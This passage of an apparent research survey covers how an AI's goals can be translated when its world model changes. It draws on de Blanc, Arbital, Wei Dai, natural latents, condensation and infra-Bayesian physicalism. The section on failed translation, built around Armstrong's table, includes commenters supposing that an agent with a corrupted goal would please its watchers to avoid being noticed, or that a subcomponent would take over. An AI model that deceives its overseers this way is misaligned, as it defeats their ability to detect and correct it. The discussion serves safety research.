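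A commenter replied that de Blanc's map is probabilistic, so the new utilities are averages and needn't jump. The corridor example supports this, since four old squares worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 give five new squares worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. But this doesn't show that the method would give a smooth result on the longer line.

Colthurst would instead choose the utility function most probable under a prior over utility functions, provided that the new positions corresponding to each old one have the right average value. On the line, (x − 4.5)/10 meets this condition and rises smoothly. The prior would have to come from "meta-preferences", such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple utility functions. Colthurst thinks the robot's designer has to supply these. For example, if a robot that avoids gambling with one resource discovers a second, its old utility function doesn't determine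 whether it should avoid gambling with that one too.

Colthurst also doubts that the map is the hard part, since evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. This is plausible for physicists, who generally know which theory they are replacing. But in universal induction, the new program may have been on the list of hypotheses from the start, with no connection to the one it replaces.

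The old goal could also serve as evidence about the new one. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (Demski, 2025) discusses what a learner can take from a simplified model it knows is wrong. A learner trained on unlimited data from that model eventually copies the model's mistakes. Demski suggests that each data point should only shift the odds, for example from 2:1 to 4:1 (a probability of 2/3 to 4/5), and that the total influence of the data should have a limit. He admits that the formal details are rushed.

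### Cases the old model never distinguished

Arbital calls the general problem "utility rebinding". A sensible diamond maximizer that discovered nuclear physics would redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and go on making diamonds. According to the entry, nobody has even a candidate formula for doing this. That claim is fair only if we exclude de Blanc's formula for small models.

Any such formula would also have to settle cases that the old model could not describe. A maker who knew nothing about nuclei never had to distinguish one kind of carbon from another. Once her agent learns about neutrons, it can tell that carbon-14 has two more of them than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The agent can know every physical fact about a stone made of carbon-14 and still not know whether to count it as a diamond.

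Arbital compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but then learn that minds are made of parts. Chimpanzees have some of these parts, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities implies an answer about chimpanzees, so choosing the definition is partly a moral decision. The entry suggests setting such cases aside and first finding a rule that works for at least the most common kind of carbon. The agent would also need a way to recognize doubtful cases and ask about them.

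Stuart Armstrong's 2011 typology of ontological crises begins with a case where translating a goal the wrong way would have drastic effects. An agent that believes in Newton's physics aims to maximize pleasure over time, and then discovers relativity. Someone travelling at about 87% of the speed of light ages one year for every two that pass on Earth. If the agent uses clocks on Earth to measure how long people stay happy, it can double the total by sending happy people off at that speed. If it counts the pleasure people feel before a fixed date on Earth, high speeds reduce the total, and the agent has a reason to stop people from moving. At walking speed, the two versions of the goal are practically the same.

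### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's principle of "rescuing the utility function" generalizes the usual reply about caloric, that warm water still has heat. Under this principle, if something valuable turns out to be made of other things, those things should by default have the same value. The entry presents this as a claim about what people should value rather than a discovery about the world. Physics shows that heat is molecular motion, but concluding that warmth is therefore worthless is also a value judgement.

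Both reactions are consistent, because neither an agent that has lost all concern for warmth nor one that values molecular motion wants to change its values. Arbital's argument is therefore for people who haven't decided yet, and it appeals to their intuition that it would be strange to value nothing merely because the world's basic parts are unfamiliar.

The principle is harder to apply when the old concept covered several things. Someone might have valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers as one kind of warmth, then learned that they are physically different. The person might still value both in the same way, or might come to feel differently about one of them. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want.

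Sometimes a goal rests on a mistake. Suppose someone who enjoys warmth comes to believe that caloric fluid makes warmth good. After the fluid theory fails, they could look for the nearest thing to caloric, which the Arbital entry suggests might be electricity, but filling a room with electricity wouldn't give them the warmth they enjoyed. The entry proposes instead to "rewind and rescue", going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and translating that. De Blanc's method should also avoid choosing electricity, because it matches states by their effects, and molecular motion has the right effect on a thermometer.

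Rewinding requires something to go back to. The person still has the feeling of warmth, but an agent whose maker wrote caloric into its utility function may have no record of why she wanted it. She could give the agent a set of rooms labelled warm or cold, or a way to ask her, though both methods have difficulties.

Arbital doesn't recommend rewinding every theory. In its example, Alice believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her belief never depended on false physics, so she may prefer to keep it and not worry about which atoms she owns. The entry leaves open how far to preserve people's explicit moral theories, because many are incoherent or cruel, but some of the best, such as the belief that all thinking beings have rights, may have developed partly through factual mistakes.

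### How people manage

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) asks whether people have a method for translating goals that agents could copy. It starts with a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. The robot's world model and utility function are both defined in terms of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it can't process the new input, and the robot crashes.

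People can learn physics without their goals breaking down. Dai thinks this is because they never really replace their models. They go on thinking in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate things, and use formulas from physics only where these improve a prediction. So they never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain or as themselves. Dai considers this approach clever but doubts it would still work if people had many copies of themselves or merged into group minds.

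One commenter saw no crisis, since learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. Another asked for a serious moral problem of this kind in the real world, and someone replied by asking when a fetus becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and whether animals can feel such pain.

Another commenter argued that everyday values already apply to the real world. The world determines a person's mental model, and the person's values apply to that model, so combining the two steps gives a value for each state of the world. This has the same form as de Blanc's translation, with the person's perception as the map. Taken literally, however, it also carries the person's mistakes into the values. A convincing fake diamond produces the same mental model as a real one, so it would have the same value, and the human simulator fails in the same way.

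Dai also considers that no good translation may exist. Many people would reject an arbitrary one, but evolution put human world models together haphazardly, and perhaps no principled rule can translate them. A commenter replied that the problem is more likely to have too many solutions than none. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in its original surroundings, many new utility functions would meet it.

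The usual human example, which both *ontological crisis* and the Tartu thesis use, is a loss of religious faith. Dai doubts that it is a severe case, because a world model containing gods, people and matter differs little from one with only people and matter. But a small change in a model can have a large effect on a goal. As one reply pointed out, someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure before avoiding any other harm may never have had to work out how to compare other harms. Once that person stops believing in God, those comparisons determine everything they do.

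### When the translation fails

Armstrong's typology describes what might happen if a method like de Blanc's went wrong in an AI system:

| Result | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent no longer understands the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its goal is scrambled, and it can't affect the result | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its goal is scrambled, but it can affect the result | People may notice the change | Very high |
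| Its goal resembles the old one with many errors | People may not notice | Maximal |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a few errors | Some precautions may survive | High |

Armstrong considers the first result unlikely because the agent's observations led it to the new model. He thinks many errors would be more dangerous than complete scrambling, because people might notice a bizarre goal. An agent with a nearly correct goal could behave as expected for a long time, as the corridor agent would if nobody counted squares.

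One commenter doubted that a bizarre goal would be easier to notice, because an agent of roughly human intelligence would realize that it was useful to please the people watching it, whatever its goal had become. Armstrong's low rating for an agent that can't affect its utility also drew objections, because such an agent might still act on the small chance that it could.

His rating of "none" assumes that a confused agent would stop. Another commenter thought this was too optimistic, because parts of the agent could keep working after its main goal had failed. For example, a component that manages the agent's memory might pursue small goals of its own on the agent's behalf. If the main goal no longer gave any direction, this component might end up in control, and the agent would become a very capable memory manager. The commenter argued that the agent would shut down safely only if its designers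 had built it in advance to do so when its preferences stopped making sense.

The critic who considered the whole design unlikely was more hopeful about translation. A realistic agent would have to extend its values to unfamiliar situations long before it faced a change in physics. If it handled those situations well, the critic thought it would very probably handle the change in physics well too.

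## Are there concepts that every accurate model must contain?

Some quantities have a counterpart in every accurate model, provided the models meet certain conditions. One could transfer a goal about such a quantity from one program to another without approximate maps like de Blanc's. John Wentworth and David Lorell have proved which quantities are guaranteed a counterpart, and Sam Eisenstat has a related theorem about whole systems of concepts. Universal induction meets only some of the conditions. Because its programs share only their percepts, the guarantee covers little more than what the percepts reveal.

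### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own models. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of two possible worlds and asks which he prefers. In one, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Unless the pictures show it, he will rank the worlds about equally, even though he would prefer the one without the genocide.

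His preference is about what happens to the people in that country, not about the pictures or his own beliefs. But "genocide" is a variable in his model, and the AI's model may be organized so differently that it has no such variable. The AI would then have to pursue a goal defined by a variable that exists only in his model. The task would be much easier if every sufficiently accurate model had to contain a counterpart to that variable.

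### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

The answer involves two properties. A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

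P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls. Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn about the second set from the first, but someone who knows it can't.

A latent is redundant if each observable determines it without help from the other:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any one patch shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable a natural latent if it is roughly redundant across parts of the data in this way and those parts are roughly independent of each other once the variable is known.

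Suppose two weather stations each send a two-digit number. The first digit is always the same at both stations, and each station picks its second digit at random. One might send 73 and the other 79. The first digit is a natural latent, because either message reveals it and the messages have nothing else in common. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables satisfy an exact constraint, such as having equal first digits, and are independent once the shared value is known.

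The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an approximate natural latent. The temperature is redundant because it can be estimated very precisely from any one sizeable chunk of the gas. Molecular motion is chaotic, so the details of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

### Why translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem states that any latent that mediates between the observables determines any latent that is redundant across them. Suppose M mediates between two observables, X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant across them. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, and R can be calculated from either one. If someone knew M but still thought R was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two calculations would be independent and would disagree half the time. But both calculations always give R, so they never disagree. Knowing M must therefore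 remove all uncertainty about R.

In the weather example, Bob might explain the messages by the motion of air molecules or by a clerk who makes up the numbers. If his latent fully explains why the messages' first digits match, it determines that digit.

The second theorem shows that, among mediators, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once X₁ is known, nothing is left to learn about it. So if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

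Alice's latent has to mediate in the second theorem because Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents fully explain the observables. The first theorem requires only that a maker's quantity be redundant and that the agent's latent mediate.

This helps explain why the goal of keeping a room warm still made sense after molecular theory replaced caloric theory. Thermometers at opposite ends of a well-mixed room show nearly the same temperature, so any theory that explains their agreement must determine that temperature. A new theory did not have to determine the total amount of caloric in the world, because no two separate observations each revealed it.

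### How much error the theorems allow

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far each condition is from holding exactly. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about the latent after seeing one observable, measured in bits of entropy. (The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.) If the mediation error is at most ε and each redundancy error is at most δ, then knowing the mediator leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent.

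In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, which is in effect the side that came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same one. Predicting it from the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, a more careful calculation halves this limit to 0.058 bits.

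The uncertainty behind this average varies from coin to coin. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, which leaves almost no uncertainty about the median for most coins, but nearly a full bit for those within about 0.03 of fair. The average would be a poor guide for an agent that could choose its coin, because the agent might end up with one of the few for which the translation fails.

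### A lamp that an accurate model can leave out

Many quantities that people care about are not redundant. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and two sensors each independently misread it 5.3% of the time. The sensors then agree about 90% of the time. In Alice's model, the lamp mediates between them.

Bob's model has no lamp. In it, a fair coin toss decides the first sensor's reading, and the second sensor copies that reading with a 10% chance of error. His predictions match Alice's, and his mediator is the first reading. But that reading doesn't determine whether Alice's lamp is on, because in her model it is wrong 5.3% of the time. If her goal is for the lamp to be lit, she can't calculate exactly from Bob's mediator whether the goal has been met.

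There is no better concept for them to share, either. A redundant latent would need to have the same value whichever sensor it was computed from, even when one reads 1 and the other reads 0. Since every combination of readings occurs sometimes, the latent would have to be a constant, and a constant can't explain why the sensors usually agree. These observables therefore have no exact natural latent, although an observer can learn a lot about either one from the other.

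More data can help. If the lamp's state doesn't change while each sensor takes 100 readings, the majority reading in either batch almost certainly shows whether the lamp is on. Any model that explains the agreement between the batches must then contain information equivalent to the state of Alice's lamp. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way. Treating 1,000 die rolls as two sets of 500, for example, gives a much tighter limit on the error than treating each roll as a separate observable.

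Even then, Bob's counterpart to the lamp might be a screen, as could also happen under de Blanc's method. The theorem guarantees a counterpart with the same relation to the observables, but Alice might not accept that counterpart as what she meant.

### How well universal induction fits the assumptions

The convergence theorem gives roughly the agreement on predictions that Wentworth and Lorell assume. However, they allow small errors only in mediation and redundancy. They require the two agents to agree exactly about the observables, and convergence brings predictions closer without necessarily making them equal. The theorem also applies to the whole mixture, and two programs that fit the same past can still disagree about the future.

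The theorems also assume that the agents divide the data into the same observables. A maker can impose a division on every program, because all the programs output the same percepts in the same order. For instance, X₁ could be the percepts before noon and X₂ those after noon, which would pick out quantities that last all day. To pick out diamonds, she would need to know which percepts carry information about diamonds, which may be hard to specify without already knowing how a diamond affects the agent's sensors.

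Mediation between the past and the future is easy to arrange. A program's complete internal state at noon mediates between the morning's percepts and the afternoon's, because it determines how the program will continue, apart from fresh random input and the agent's later actions. The state must therefore determine anything that the morning's and the afternoon's percepts each reveal. But the state may include a record of everything that has happened so far, and the theorem doesn't show where in this record to look. A smaller latent that a person could examine might not mediate. If two cameras record at the same moment, even the program's state just before then might not mediate between them, because the program could next toss a coin and send the result to both.

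Another limit is that the programs in universal induction share only percepts. Two people can also agree about objects, so their observables might be the positions of two stones, but for the programs, X₁ and X₂ have to be parts of the percept history. A redundant latent is then something that anyone could calculate from the percepts alone, so a goal about it is a goal over percepts, which doesn't need translating.

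The theorem still shows that very different programs must contain certain information, so a maker has a reason to look for it. But it doesn't cover the diamond in the sealed box, because no later percept depends on the diamond. It also assumes a fixed relation between the latent and the observables, which an agent could break by tampering with its cameras.

### Natural latents in shortest programs

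*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* adapts the theory to universal induction by replacing probabilities with program lengths. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender points to a drawing to check, then serves what the customer expected. Both are universal predictors, and neither has seen nearly enough examples to learn the other's categories. The puzzle is why they agree about what counts as the same kind of drink.

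The answer is to split each description into a string shared by all the data points and a remainder for each one. Suppose that the shortest description of each of two pictures is 1,000 bits long, and that the shortest description of both together is 1,600 bits long. A shared string of 400 bits and two remainders of 600 bits each reach all three minimum lengths, since 400 + 600 = 1,000 for each picture and 400 + 600 + 600 = 1,600 for the pair. The shared string mediates because the description of the whole set is as short as possible, and it is redundant because each picture's description is as short as possible.

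Other ways of splitting the descriptions fail one of the tests. If the shared string contains the whole of the first picture, the pair still takes 1,600 bits, but the second picture alone also takes 1,600. If the shared string is empty, each picture takes 1,000 bits, but the pair takes 2,000.

The main theorem is that a short program can compute any redundant string from any mediating string. The limit on the program's length includes the errors in the two conditions and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths involved. Given two natural latents over the same data, a similarly short program can compute either one from the other.

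The theorem is encouraging for anyone who needs an interpretation map. The shortest program for the whole data set, with a little extra code for picking out individual data points, is a mediator. A short map can therefore extract any redundant string from it, however the program works inside. The theorem also assumes that both agents use the same Turing machine, as all of AIXI's programs do.

But a map with a short description may take an astronomically long time to run. A typical proof in this field uses a program that runs every program of a certain length until a particular one halts. The map also doesn't have to examine the parts of the program that represent drinks or diamonds. Since every data point contains the redundant string, the map could run the program and work from its output.

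To handle several kinds of drink, the customer and bartender each look for groups in which the drinks share a natural latent and have no information in common with the drinks in other groups. If such a grouping exists, it is unique, because any two drinks with information in common must belong to the same group. The post assumes that both predictors already divide the world into individual drinks, and calls this its "most egregious simplification". It also acknowledges that there may be no natural latent. Two pictures can have 400 bits of information in common even when no single string contains that information, just as the two sensors usually agreed without sharing a redundant latent.

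### Condensation

A natural latent is a single concept shared by all the observables, but an ordinary world model contains many concepts, each relevant to only part of the model. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, concerns when two people would organize the same information into the same concepts. According to *Elementary Condensation* (2026), the theory's central claim is that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data.

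Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The cost is the total length of the notebooks fetched, and the clerk's reading and thinking are free. If the questions are "What is in the first picture?" and "What is in the second?", the costs in bits are:

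| Notebooks | First picture | Second picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| One notebook per picture | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A shared notebook and one for each remainder | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. Universal induction, by contrast, favors short descriptions of the whole history, as in the first row. Demski points out that the shortest program for some data can be an incomprehensible mess rather than something like a good scientific theory. According to his *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), the advantage of condensation is that someone can answer a typical question by retrieving a small part of the information.

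The version in Eisenstat's paper uses probabilities, with expected information in place of length. The questions become random variables, called givens, and the notebooks become latent variables, each with a list of the givens it contributes to. The score also lets broadly relevant latents help encode narrower ones, just as a notebook on differential equations could shorten one on fluid mechanics.

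Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, list the conditions for a perfect condensation. The latents that contribute to a given must together determine it, and any one of the givens a latent contributes to must be enough to determine that latent. The latents must also form a Bayes net in which arrows run from broader latents to narrower ones. If two people have perfect condensations of the same givens, each latent in one condensation, together with all the broader latents above it, determines its counterpart in the other.

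The condition on recovery is again redundancy, but each latent needs to be redundant only across the givens it contributes to. Suppose the desk adds a third picture with nothing in common with the first two. A latent that is redundant across all three pictures would be empty, but a condensation still has a 400-bit latent for the first two. It also has latents for what is unique to each picture, which a natural latent leaves out. Gillen and Chiang prove that agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement between condensations.

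An example of the theory uses 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones describes the complete set as efficiently as possible, but it describes most smaller sets inefficiently, because describing a late point means retrieving the earlier ones. A model with latents for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' common shape does much better. Its score is still not perfect, because a single point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is.

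### Worlds that don't divide neatly

Demski warns that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. For example, a staircase lamp may have a switch at each end of the stairs, and flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. The three questions are which way each switch is set and whether the lamp is on. If someone sets the switches at random, any two answers determine the third, so a perfect condensation would need only two bits. But any two answers are independent, so no two questions can share a notebook. Each question therefore needs its own notebook of at least one bit, for a total of at least three bits.

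A librarian could drop the lamp's notebook and work out the lamp's state from the two switches. She could equally well keep the lamp's notebook, drop one switch's, and work out that switch's position from the lamp and the other switch. The data give no reason to prefer either choice, so two good librarians could disagree about whether the lamp is a basic concept.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a looser condition. Any sufficiently large set of the relevant observations must determine a latent, but a single observation need not. In his example, each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two biased dice. One sum reveals little about either die, but if every die contributes to many sums in different combinations, the sums together reveal all the biases. He expects that if the latents also contribute to sufficiently different sets of observations,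 two good condensations will match one to one. He notes that this definition still contains somewhat arbitrary choices, and he would like less artificial examples.

Concepts at neighbouring scales can be hard to separate. Suppose one latent describes the overall shape of a tree and another describes a branch. An observer can work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch if the branch is small. But information about a large branch is also information about the tree, so the boundary between the two concepts becomes partly arbitrary.

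Eisenstat's simplest example is a random walk, in which a point moves one step left or right with equal probability each time. One person summarizes a walk of 1,000 steps by recording the position at step 500, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another first divides the walk at step 450 instead. Both descriptions are good, but the positions at steps 450 and 500 typically differ by about seven. If the second person also has a record for step 550, the typical error in estimating the position at step 500 falls to about five. So each of one person's variables can be roughly estimated from a few of the other's, even though no two variables match exactly. A goal defined by one variable might therefore be approximated using a combination of several others.

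The version of the theory closest to universal induction has a further difficulty. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. Ideally, one latent would record the 70% figure and each bit would have its own latent. A good code needs only about 0.88 bits per bit of data, but each separate latent needs at least one whole bit, so encoding 1,000 bits this way wastes about 119 bits. The condensation has to either leave out the 70% figure or combine bits that have nothing else in common. One possible solution, which the post attributes to Eisenstat, is to have the top latent specify a probability distribution for scoring the others.

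### Do different minds really converge?

Wentworth and Lorell offer three kinds of evidence that convergence is common in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have identified most of the likely meanings. Researchers have found features in neural networks that people can interpret. Engineers can often merge separately trained networks, or join parts of one to another, because the networks' representations are similar enough.

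Shared data and scale could explain much of this without natural latents. Modern networks learn largely from text and pictures that people made, so they may copy human concepts. Larger networks also have more internal features, which makes it more likely that some will match by chance. People may share concepts because they have similar brains and senses and deal with objects of similar sizes.

The objection about data weakens the evidence more than it weakens the theorem. The theorem assumes that the agents agree about the observables, so we should expect learners with similar data to form similar concepts. But that similarity is weak evidence about learners with very different data. A better test would compare systems that study the same objects through different senses, and would check any matches against those found between unrelated networks of the same size.

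A commenter on Demski's review doubted that different types of AI share universal data structures. The reply was that Eisenstat's theory gives some evidence that they do, because it proves that different minds would organize information in similar ways under some conditions. The commenter remained pessimistic about such theories, arguing that they are too general to prove much without questionable assumptions, which can make their theorems easy to misinterpret. The commenter also objected that they leave out important matters such as how much computation is needed. In the review, Demski also lists computational demands as a limitation, but regards the theory as an early one with many examples still to work out.

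The objectivity of the shared concepts also depends on the choice of givens. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoids calling the givens observations because dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and is more interested in what different agents can have in common than in a single correct description of the world. Nevertheless, if everyone accepts the same givens, the mathematics of condensation gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

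Even if a natural latent exists, a system may have no reason to represent it explicitly. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator and so takes the least space to store or bandwidth to send. They expect the same of systems whose conclusions must not depend on any single input. People also have reason to organize their models around shared concepts because they need to talk to each other. AIXI has unlimited computing power and no need to make itself understood, so its best program may determine the temperature of a room without storing it anywhere.

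## Can goals be defined over computations instead of physical things?

A goal can be defined over computations if its designer can write a program that she wants to be run. Discoveries in physics may change what we think atoms are made of, but they can't change the result of 7 × 9. A goal about which programs run, and with what results, therefore needs no translation after an ontology shift, but it does need a rule for deciding which programs a given world is running. A drawback of the most developed rule is that an agent can never prefer that a program not run. The approach also suits goals about minds better than goals about physical objects such as diamonds.

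### Preferences over how programs run

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The most immediate consequence of returning Y is the mathematical fact that every program that calls S with input X will receive Y. Dai treats the physical universe as one such program, with the agent as a subroutine.

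The designer gives S a list of programs and a utility function over their execution histories, which are complete records of how the programs run. S estimates how the programs would run given each possible output, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, adds that the designer must specify the possible inputs and outputs, and the execution histories that each program might produce.

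In one of Dai's examples, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that pays ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses always ends up with $100. Dai's agent pays even after it has seen heads, because it still cares about how the program runs when the coin lands tails.

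The theory became known as updateless decision theory because percepts never remove a program from the list or change its weight. The designer decides what she wants from every program before the first percept arrives, so no later discovery can make her goal undefined. But if the list contained every program that universal induction considers, she would still need an interpretation map for each one. Dai calls it a major open problem how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs.

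### Gliders in every possible universe

Vanessa Kosoy tried to write such a utility function in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015). Her example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each full or empty and change by a simple fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern of full cells that travels across the grid. An agent inside the Game of Life can easily have the goal of making gliders. Kosoy wanted to put this agent in a wider range of universes, where it would look for places that follow the Game of Life's rules and make gliders there.

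She represents a universe as an infinite sequence of bits, weighted by the universal prior. The bits are not percepts, and they have no fixed relation to any description of physics. The designer chooses an encoding that pairs each sequence with one history of the grid, including histories that break the rules. Utility rises with the number of gliders in the cells that obey the rules and falls with the number of cells that don't. Utility is bounded, so the expected values converge.

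The designer therefore fixes a reference machine and an encoding in advance. After that, physics can't affect the goal. In a follow-up, Squark (2015), in *The Role of Physics in UDT*, argues that discovering a theory of physics only lets the agent approximate its calculations. (Squark was Kosoy's username.)

Readers of the 2015 post questioned the encoding. Kosoy argued that changing the encoding, like changing the reference machine, alters the weights only by a limited factor, which becomes negligible once an agent has plenty of evidence. A commenter replied that the factor here multiplies utilities, which evidence can't correct. This seems right, since the same is true of interpretation maps. Kosoy conceded that one could treat only the product of utility and weight as meaningful. The choice of reference machine would then be part of the goal.

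The commenter also thought that the encoding hid most of the difficulty. If the gliders are in a Game of Life running on a computer, someone has to specify how to find them among the computer's electrons. Dai knew of no strong argument that an agent should care about each universe in proportion to its universal prior, and thought the idea plausible only because there was no good alternative.

### Beliefs about programs and physics together

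*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) replaces the hand-picked encoding with a general rule for finding out which programs a universe runs. Its agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each policy by the worst case, as Wyeth and Hutter's agents do with missing probability. Here the worst case is the highest expected loss, where loss is the opposite of utility. Suppose the agent believes only that the lamp is on with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, and its loss is 1 if the lamp is off and 0 if it is on. The worst case is a probability of 0.2, which gives an expected loss of 0.8.

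Kosoy and Appel use sets of distributions because an agent that is part of the world can't contain a complete description of something larger than itself. A set can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that a paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule for updating beliefs represented this way.

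Next, the agent needs beliefs about what programs output. Kosoy and Appel use the term "computational universe" for a table that gives one possible output for each program in a finite list. For one program that outputs a single bit, there are two possible tables, and for ten such programs there are 1,024. Only one table is mathematically correct, but the agent treats the others as possible too.

A hypothesis is then a joint belief about tables and physical states. Each hypothesis can have its own kind of physical state, so one can describe caloric and another can describe molecules, but all hypotheses use the same tables.

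When a reader asked whether ordinary probabilities would be enough, Kosoy answered that they would make nearly every program count as always running. To determine whether the universe is calculating 2 + 2, the agent has to treat the answer as unknown and check whether anything physical would change if the answer were different.

### Which programs does a physical state run?

Kosoy and Appel's rule, the bridge transform, takes a joint belief and pairs each physical state with α, the set of tables that the state does not rule out. If every table in α gives the same output for a program, the universe is running that program.

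*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If one table in α gives the product as 16 and another gives it as 42, then nothing in the universe can depend on the product. In such a universe, nobody has worked out 7 × 9 in their head or on a working calculator, and nobody has arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

The formal test for α must hold for every rule s that replaces each table with some table, possibly the same one. The test applies s to the correct table and discards the cases where the new table is not in α. The original joint belief must already allow what remains. A physical state can therefore leave a table open only if the agent's belief allows that state to occur with that table.

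The smallest example has one program that outputs 0 or 1 and one light that is on or off. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the output but believes that the light depends on it as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The two rows overlap by 0.3 in the first column and 0.1 in the second, for a total of 0.4. A universe could produce these probabilities without always running the program. It would set the light without running the program with probability 0.4, and in that case turn it on with probability 0.75. It would run the program and make the light copy the output with probability 0.6. The light would then be on with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.9 if the output is 1, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 if the output is 0.

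So the highest possible probability that the program doesn't run is 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that for any two rows this maximum is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the rows. Here the distance is (0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.6. If the rows were identical, the program might never run, and if the light always copied the output, the program would certainly run.

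This test also rules out the clock that someone labels as playing chess, because the clock would show the same time whatever the chess program's next move was. But the result depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the clock. If a hypothesis allows only one output for a program, then under that hypothesis the program counts as run in every physical state. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the result may still be objective, because once an agent has learned the output, the agent's own physical state records it. They leave a more formal account to future work.

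The agent's loss function takes the correct table and the set α as inputs and does not refer to physical states, so the same function applies under both the fluid and molecular theories of heat. In the comments, Kosoy says the framework solves ontology identification by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology.

Kosoy and Appel also prove that, under the transform, replacing a description of the world with a more detailed one consistent with it can only narrow the agent's uncertainty about which programs run or leave it unchanged. The uncertainty stays the same if the agent could fill in the extra detail from the old description without running any more programs. De Blanc's method of matching states has no comparable guarantee.

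The agent's own source code is one of the programs on the list. The agent can therefore find itself in a universe by asking which inputs its code is running on, and a hypothesis doesn't need extra bits to locate the agent.

### Why the agent can't want a program not to run

The bridge transform sets a minimum on what runs but no maximum. In the example, the program runs with probability at least 0.6 and possibly as high as 1. Kosoy and Appel allow this because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on other programs.

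Suppose the agent can either leave the light as it is or disconnect it from the program, so that the rows of the table become identical. Its worst expected losses are:

| Goal | Leave the light connected | Disconnect it |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs (loss of 1 if it doesn't) | 0.4 | 1 |
| The program doesn't run (loss of 1 if it does) | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants the program to run has a good reason to leave the light connected. If the agent instead wants the program not to run, it has no reason to do anything, because in the worst case the program is running somewhere anyway.

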